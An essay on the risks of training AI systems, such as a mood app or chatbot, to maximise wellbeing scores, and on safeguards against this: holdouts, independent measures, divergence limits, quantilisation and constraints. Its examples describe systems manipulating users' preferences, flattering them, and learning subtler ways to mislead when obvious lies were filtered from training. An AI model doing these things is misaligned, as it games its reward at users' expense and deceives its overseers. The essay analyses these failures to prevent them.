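where EU_θ is the expected total reward by standard θ. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that no other passing plan improves on for one standard without making things worse for another. In the mood app, this rule correctly rejects changing the user's taste, because 4.00 is less than 4.50. But it also rejects more evenings with friends, because 6.75 is less than 6.88. The user doesn't hold the changed standard, and would acquire it only if the app went to work on them, yet it is enough to veto a plan that the user would welcome. The designer could exclude standards that result from manipulation, but would then have to decide what counts as manipulation.

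We can't make this decision from the numbers alone, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can describe influence that seems objectionable or desirable, depending on the story. If the example involved evenings in the pub instead of evenings with friends, and running instead of videos, the app would turn a reluctant runner into a keen one, which many people would call good coaching. The initial objective would rule this out for the same reason that it protected the friendships.

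Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose it takes 30 days of videos to change the user's taste, at an average rating of 4 instead of the 5 that more evenings with friends would bring. The app loses 30 points over that time, then gains 2 points a day, so it breaks even on day 45. If it adds up ratings over 30 days, it will arrange evenings with friends, and if it adds them up over 60, it will change the user's taste. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in cases with two standards and a one-way change, a long enough horizon will favour influence if influence permanently raises the average real-time reward above what is possible without it.

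A system will avoid clickbait only if it looks far enough ahead, because a misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the site less later. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues' examples are all small and hypothetical. They prove that each objective fails in some cases, but not in most. The definitions of influence also depend on knowing how the person would have changed without the system, which is hard to establish for an app somebody has used for years. The researchers assume that the system knows all of the person's possible standards, but in practice it would have to learn them, which would make the choice even harder. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

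Even a perfectly accurate score might not be worth maximising. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank and believed that everything was real. A person in the machine could rate every evening at 10 and be right about how it felt. A hedonist should conclude that this life lacks nothing. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. Some people may refuse only because they are attached to the life they know, so the refusal doesn't prove hedonism false. On a desire theory, the machine fails someone who wants real friends. But if an optimiser first persuaded that person not to care whether their friends were real, the machine would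 fulfil their new desires. A desire theorist could then object only by giving some weight to the person's former desires.

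## How can a wellbeing measure be protected while it is being optimised?

Developers can check a wellbeing score against evidence the optimiser never uses, limit how strongly they optimise for it, or keep wellbeing scores out of training altogether. Each safeguard prevents only some failures. At present, using wellbeing scores to check a system is easier to justify than using them to train one.

### People and questions left out

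A bandit that randomises its suggestions can show that walks work better than phone calls, but the developer needs a holdout to find out whether a year of optimised suggestions has left users better off. A holdout is a randomly chosen group that keeps getting the original version of the app. Seasons and regression to the mean affect the holdout and the other users equally, so apart from luck and missing answers, any difference between their scores comes from the optimisation.

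The holdout can be small if the app has many users. Suppose the developer wants to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in life satisfaction. With half the users in the holdout, this takes 3,136 people, so 1,568 miss out on any benefit. With a 10% holdout, it takes 8,711 people, but only 871 miss out.

A holdout removes confounding but doesn't make the score a better measure of wellbeing. If the optimised app flatters users just before the evening rating, they will give higher ratings than the holdout group, and the comparison will correctly show that the app raised the ratings.

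To detect this kind of distortion, the developer needs a second measure that is never used in training. The app could learn from the evening rating while a researcher interviews a random sample of users every month. Suppose that, in the effort model from an earlier section, flattery raises the evening rating but has no effect on the interviews. When total effort goes from 4 to 9 units, the evening rating rises from 4 to 6.5 and the interview score stays at 4. The developer can see that the two measures no longer agree, but can't see that wellbeing has fallen to 3.

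The second measure stops being independent once the developer selects for it. Suppose a harmful version of the app has a 10% chance of passing the interview check by luck. If the developer keeps submitting harmful versions until one passes, the chance that one passes within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Repeating the check once on new users before releasing that version would reduce the chance of a harmful release to about 9%.

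A follow-up some weeks later can also serve as the second measure, and it shows whether gains have faded. It comes too late to guide individual suggestions, which is why developers look for surrogate outcomes, but it can show which of two versions of the app is better. It won't show whether the app has changed what people want, because they will answer by their new standards.

### Why several questionnaires may not help

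A developer could also average several questionnaires. If J questionnaires have the same error variance σ² and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of the average is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging three questionnaires with independent errors reduces the error variance to 33% of that of a single questionnaire. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 1/3 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 87%. Afrin and Shihab (2026) apply the same standard formula to panels of AI judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

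| Number of questionnaires | Error variance left, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 80% |

The 0.8 is only an illustration, but errors in self-reports probably correlate, because the same person fills in every questionnaire in the same mood. A user who has just talked to a flattering chatbot may give higher answers on all three.

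Averaging several questionnaires also gives less protection against optimisation when their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors are light-tailed and average zero, the score of the highest-scoring of K options overstates its quality by at most √(2v × log K) on average, where v is the error variance of the averaged score. If the errors aren't normally distributed, v has to be a suitable upper limit on the variance. With 100 options and a single questionnaire, the limit is 3.0 standard deviations of that questionnaire's error. Using three questionnaires lowers it to 1.8 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.8 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

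Questionnaires can agree closely even when their average is inaccurate, because disagreement reflects only the errors they don't share. If three questionnaires each have an error variance of 1, the average squared deviation from their mean is 0.67 when their errors are independent and 0.13 when their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging reduces error less in the correlated case, even though the questionnaires agree more closely.

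A developer also can't find the shared error by studying the answers more closely. Suppose all three questionnaires give a user an 8. The user's wellbeing may be 8 and the answers accurate, or it may be 6 and all the answers 2 points too high. Both explanations predict the same data. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that, without outside evidence or further assumptions, scores can't reveal an error that all of them share.

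Measures of other kinds, such as sleep, time spent with friends or a report by somebody who knows the user well, can help reveal errors that all the questionnaires share. But these measures have errors too. If a developer treats a report by the user's sister as the truth, any mistake she makes will look like a mistake shared by all the questionnaires. A second outside measure, such as a sleep record, can solve this. The developer calculates how far the questionnaires are from the sister's report and how far they are from the sleep record, then takes the covariance of the two gaps. If her errors are unrelated to those in the sleep record and the questionnaires, they drop out on average. The method fails if the app has led the family, as well as the user, to overrate the user's wellbeing, because her errors are then related to those in the questionnaires.

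Combining several measures can reduce overoptimisation, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined the scores of several reward models in experiments with language models. This worked better when the reward models were trained separately from the start than when they differed only in their final training. Some problems remained because all the models made similar mistakes.

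### Staying close to a starting policy

Another safeguard is to keep the app's messages close to those the developer already trusts. This addresses failures that occur when optimisation leads to unfamiliar inputs.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting policy under which the score and the true target are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the score makes the true target worse than it was under that policy. In one simulation, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the score is the average speed of traffic. Among normal drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars optimised for average speed block the slip roads, so motorway traffic moves freely while everyone behind them waits indefinitely.

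Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain in the true target. For wellbeing, it is

gain in wellbeing ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy, and r is the correlation between score and wellbeing. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. If the app switches to always sending the same message, which used to make up a share q of all messages, χ² is 1/q − 1.

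Suppose that each message has a fixed score, that scores average 6 under the starting policy with a standard deviation of 2, and that r is 0.8. One message makes up 20% of the starting policy and scores 9, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the app sends only this message, χ² is 4, and wellbeing must rise by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If the app instead sends only a flattering message that makes up 2% of the starting policy and has a perfect score of 10, the score rises by 2 standard deviations, but χ² is 49 and the amount subtracted rises from 1.2 to 4.2. The lower limit on the change in wellbeing is therefore negative, so users may be worse off.

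Chatbot developers usually limit the KL divergence instead, which penalises increases in rare outputs less heavily. In the earlier example, a model began to send an overrated message once in a thousand times instead of once in a million. The KL divergence was only 0.006 nats, while the chi-squared divergence was about 1. If the model sent the message once in a hundred times, the KL divergence would be 0.08 nats and the chi-squared divergence about 100.

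Kwa and colleagues think a fixed cap on KL divergence probably gives poor results when errors are heavy-tailed. Without moving further from the starting policy, the system can raise its average score by making its few overrated outputs more extreme, and the quality of the rest can decline.

Limiting how far each action departs from the starting policy can still allow large changes in outcomes. In another of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a system gives insulin to people with diabetes, and its score puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The system can stay close to the starting policy by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, but the patients' blood sugar still ends up far outside the healthy range. A mood app could likewise make its messages slightly more flattering than usual every day and eventually make the user dependent on it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit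 how often the system reaches each situation, as well as what it does there. The table gives the true reward in four of their tests, where higher is better.

| Test | Starting policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
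| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a limit, the true reward fell below the starting policy's in every test. The chi-squared limit prevented this and improved the true reward somewhat. In the chatbot test, limiting actions and limiting situations are equivalent, so the last two columns differ only in the type of divergence.

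However, these figures are for the limit strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't observe wellbeing can't choose the strength this way. The theory suggests a value, but that value depends on r, which is also unknown for wellbeing. Staying close to the starting policy is also undesirable if that policy does harm.

### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation limits optimisation by picking at random from the highest-scoring options of a trusted starting policy, such as the best 10%, instead of taking the top one. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even though we don't know which one is rotten.

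Consider again the app whose surrogate model is right about 999 messages in 1,000 but ranks the remaining, manipulative one first. With the same true effects as before, quantilisation gives these results:

| The app picks at random from | Chance of a manipulative message | Average true effect |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| The top 10% | 1% | 0.17 |
| The top 1% | 10% | 0.22 |
| The top 0.2% | 50% | 0.07 |
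| The top 0.1% | 100% | −0.20 |

Picking from the top 1% works best here, but to choose that figure, the developer would have to know how common manipulative messages are. The developer can, however, know a limit on the expected harm in advance. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Jessica Taylor's work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that picking from the top 10% has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the starting policy, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times.

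MIRI also mentions that quantilisation works badly when the system has to choose repeatedly. Suppose flattery is harmless once a week but harmful seven days in a row. If the starting policy has an independent 5% chance of flattering each day, the chance that it flatters all week is less than one in a billion. If flattering messages get the highest scores, an app that picks from the top 10% of messages will flatter on half of all days, and the chance of a full week rises to 0.8%. Making flattery ten times as likely each day therefore makes a full week of it ten million times as likely.

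The limit also assumes that harms don't cancel against benefits. Suppose 90% of the starting policy's messages strengthen users' friendships by 0.1 points and 10% weaken them by 0.9, so the average effect is zero. If the harmful messages have the highest scores, picking from the top 10% selects only those. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that quantilisation offers the best guarantee if there is a ceiling on the benefits that the score leaves out. If there is only a limit on the harms it leaves out, either copying the starting policy or optimising fully offers a better guarantee. If there is neither, quantilisation guarantees nothing.

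Carey also tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks: a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. It beat full optimisation of a flawed score in all three. But it clearly beat plain imitation of human players, the behaviour it started from, only in the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

This protection also depends on the starting policy, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. A mood app could start from messages written by counsellors, but those messages haven't necessarily benefited users.

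*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that limiting the amount of optimisation reduces performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts good plans along with bad ones. This objection is weaker for a mood app, where the possible gain is small and the developer can't check wellbeing directly. The paper also discusses training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon. Such training would not reward an app for spending a month changing a user's taste to raise later ratings, but it also would not reward benefits that take longer to appear.

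### Bounds on specified harms

A developer can also forbid particular harms, even if allowing them would raise the score. For example, the app could maximise mood on the condition that no more than 2% of users develop clinical symptoms and that users don't see their friends less often. This protects a minority whose losses would not show in an average. But the developer has to think of each harm first, and Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints merely replace the difficulty of designing a reward with that of specifying the constraints.

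Rare harms are also hard to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a trial of 1,000 people found no cases of a harm, the harm's true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A developer would need about 33,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.14%.

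Automated detection makes larger samples possible but produces false alarms. If 0.07% of users showed signs, there would be 70 such people among 100,000 users. A detector that finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 67 people correctly and 999 wrongly. If the developer used the number of flags as the bound, the system could stay within it by steering people away from the words that trigger the detector, without reducing their distress.

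### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues want developers to go further and make long-term wellbeing a training target, at least in an optional mode. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would explain its objections briefly, and users could overrule it.

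Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. If the assistant repeats it for weeks, the user may put off looking honestly at the situation, even though no single reply would receive a bad rating.

Researchers have proposed three kinds of training signal. The easiest to obtain is a set of markers for single replies, such as whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites them to consider another person's perspective, and offers support without endorsing the user's account. Researchers can score these markers immediately but would still have to show that they predict better outcomes. An assistant trained on these markers could also learn to ask about the other person's perspective in every reply, whether or not asking helps.

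The second kind is the surrogate model from the first section, which predicts how a conversation will turn out. Anderson and colleagues suggest a way to use its predictions without changing which behaviour earns the most reward overall. After each reply, the system receives the change in the prediction as reward, and at the end it receives the real outcome minus the last prediction. Suppose the prediction starts at 5 and a flattering reply raises it to 7, but the user later reports a 4. The system gains 2 points for the reply and loses 3 at the end, for a total of −1, which is the real outcome minus the first prediction. If the developer leaves out the real outcome to save money, the system keeps the 2 points for the flattering reply.

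The third kind of signal takes the most resources. It compares whole conversations and favours those that people later regret less. This avoids working out which reply made the difference, but the developer has to wait for the outcomes. Anderson and colleagues propose combining these signals with separate targets for truthfulness and autonomy, and with limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

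Anderson and colleagues also answer four objections. One is that training on immediate preferences is the right default, since most people want an assistant that does as they ask. They reply that an optional mode leaves the default unchanged. This meets the objection but protects fewer people, and those who most enjoy flattery may be the least likely to choose a coach. People who choose the mode will also differ from those who don't, so a developer would have to test it by offering it to a random group. If a third of them accepted, the average effect across the group would be a third as large, and the trial would need nine times as many people to detect it.

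They answer the charge of paternalism by pointing to choice, transparency and the right to switch back, but concede that defaults and labels still influence people. This answer is reasonable for users who know what they want, but less convincing once an assistant has spent months influencing their preferences.

Some critics would rather add product features, such as break reminders or a choice of modes, than change the training. Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained for approval will keep working against such features. They don't test this claim, but an experiment by Williams and colleagues supports it. When a filter removed conversations with obvious lies from the training data, the model learned subtler ways to mislead users.

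The hardest objection is that long-term measurement is too noisy and invasive to train on. Anderson and colleagues agree that it is difficult, and propose that users opt in and developers collect as little data as possible. They also point out that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which affect people in the long run too. This is a good argument against the present targets, but it doesn't show that a developer could train on long-term measurements.

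Suppose a new version of an assistant raises life satisfaction a month later by 0.1 standard deviations. Comparing it with the old version takes 1,568 follow-up answers for each version, which a large developer could easily collect. Suppose also that the benefit comes in equal parts from 100 replies. To learn which of two replies is better at one point in the conversation, the developer would need about 15.7 million answers for each reply. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Collecting that many answers might therefore be possible for one choice between replies, but training involves an enormous number of such choices.

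Each comparison between whole conversations is only weak evidence of which version is better. If one person talks to the better version and another to the old one, the first person will report higher satisfaction only about 53% of the time. More data can average out this noise, but not the bias that arises if people who regret a conversation are less likely to answer.

The reply on noise therefore works for evaluation but not yet for training. Anderson and colleagues come close to this position when they suggest using follow-ups first for evaluation and then for training "where validated". But a measure that passes every validation test before optimisation can still become invalid once a system is optimised against it.

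### Using the scores only for evaluation

Developers can instead use wellbeing scores only to decide whether to release a system, and never to train it. Lehman and Ngo support this in their essay in The Gradient, where they argue that wellbeing measures should not become direct targets. They want many imperfect measures that developers can revise, covering what a model can do, how it behaves, how people use it and how it affects them. For autonomy, a developer could test whether the model understands what a user is trying to achieve, whether it asks questions before giving answers, whether it takes over tasks that people find meaningful, and whether people feel more in control of their lives. If the model does well on the first three tests but people feel no more in control, the developer knows that those tests are missing something.

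However, the same essay proposes training models on feedback from therapists and on short-term signs of long-term wellbeing. These are proxies too, so its proposals don't consistently keep wellbeing measures out of training.

Using a wellbeing score only for evaluation still involves some optimisation, because developers release the version that scores best. But choosing the best of 10 versions produces only about 1.4 nats of KL divergence, compared with roughly 10 from reinforcement learning in OpenAI's early experiments. The score is therefore likely to remain informative for longer than if it were used for training.

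The drawback is that a developer can use evaluation to reject a bad version but not to create a good one. Suppose the effects of 10 chatbot versions, measured in standard deviations of life satisfaction, have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. A perfectly accurate evaluation would find one that adds about 0.08. If training for approval has lowered the mean to −0.2, the best version will still do harm, and the developer can only use the evaluation to decide not to release it. So keeping wellbeing scores out of training does little good if the developer keeps training for something that damages wellbeing.

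For now, it seems better to use these scores to evaluate models than to train them. A developer who finds that a measure is misleading can change the test, but if the model was trained on that measure, it may have to be retrained, and its users may already have suffered.

### What OpenAI says it measures

OpenAI's public statements describe a mixture of the two approaches. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it cares more about whether users did what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people may also return because they have become dependent, and in the French experiment daily personal conversations made people lonelier. OpenAI says that after the sycophantic update of April 2025 it changed how it uses feedback and began to improve its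 measures of long-term usefulness, but the statement doesn't specify those measures.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests. OpenAI defines good and bad replies in detailed guides, but it uses these guides both to train the model and to track its performance, so they are not a separate measure kept out of training.

Clinicians' ratings gave OpenAI a partly separate check on its automated test of conversations about emotional reliance. In the automated test, acceptable replies rose from 50% with the previous GPT-5 model to 97% with the new one, so unacceptable replies fell by 94%. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Because the two comparisons used different older models, the gap between 94% and 42% doesn't prove that OpenAI had overoptimised for its automated test, though overoptimisation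 could produce such a gap. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

These tests measure the quality of replies, not how users' lives go afterwards. OpenAI has studied users' wellbeing separately, in research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It reports that brief use of voice conversations was associated with better wellbeing, and prolonged daily use with worse outcomes. A rating taken after a short conversation would have missed the second result. In February 2026, OpenAI announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Such tests may reveal replies that become worse over time, but they cannot show whether the advice would help a real person.
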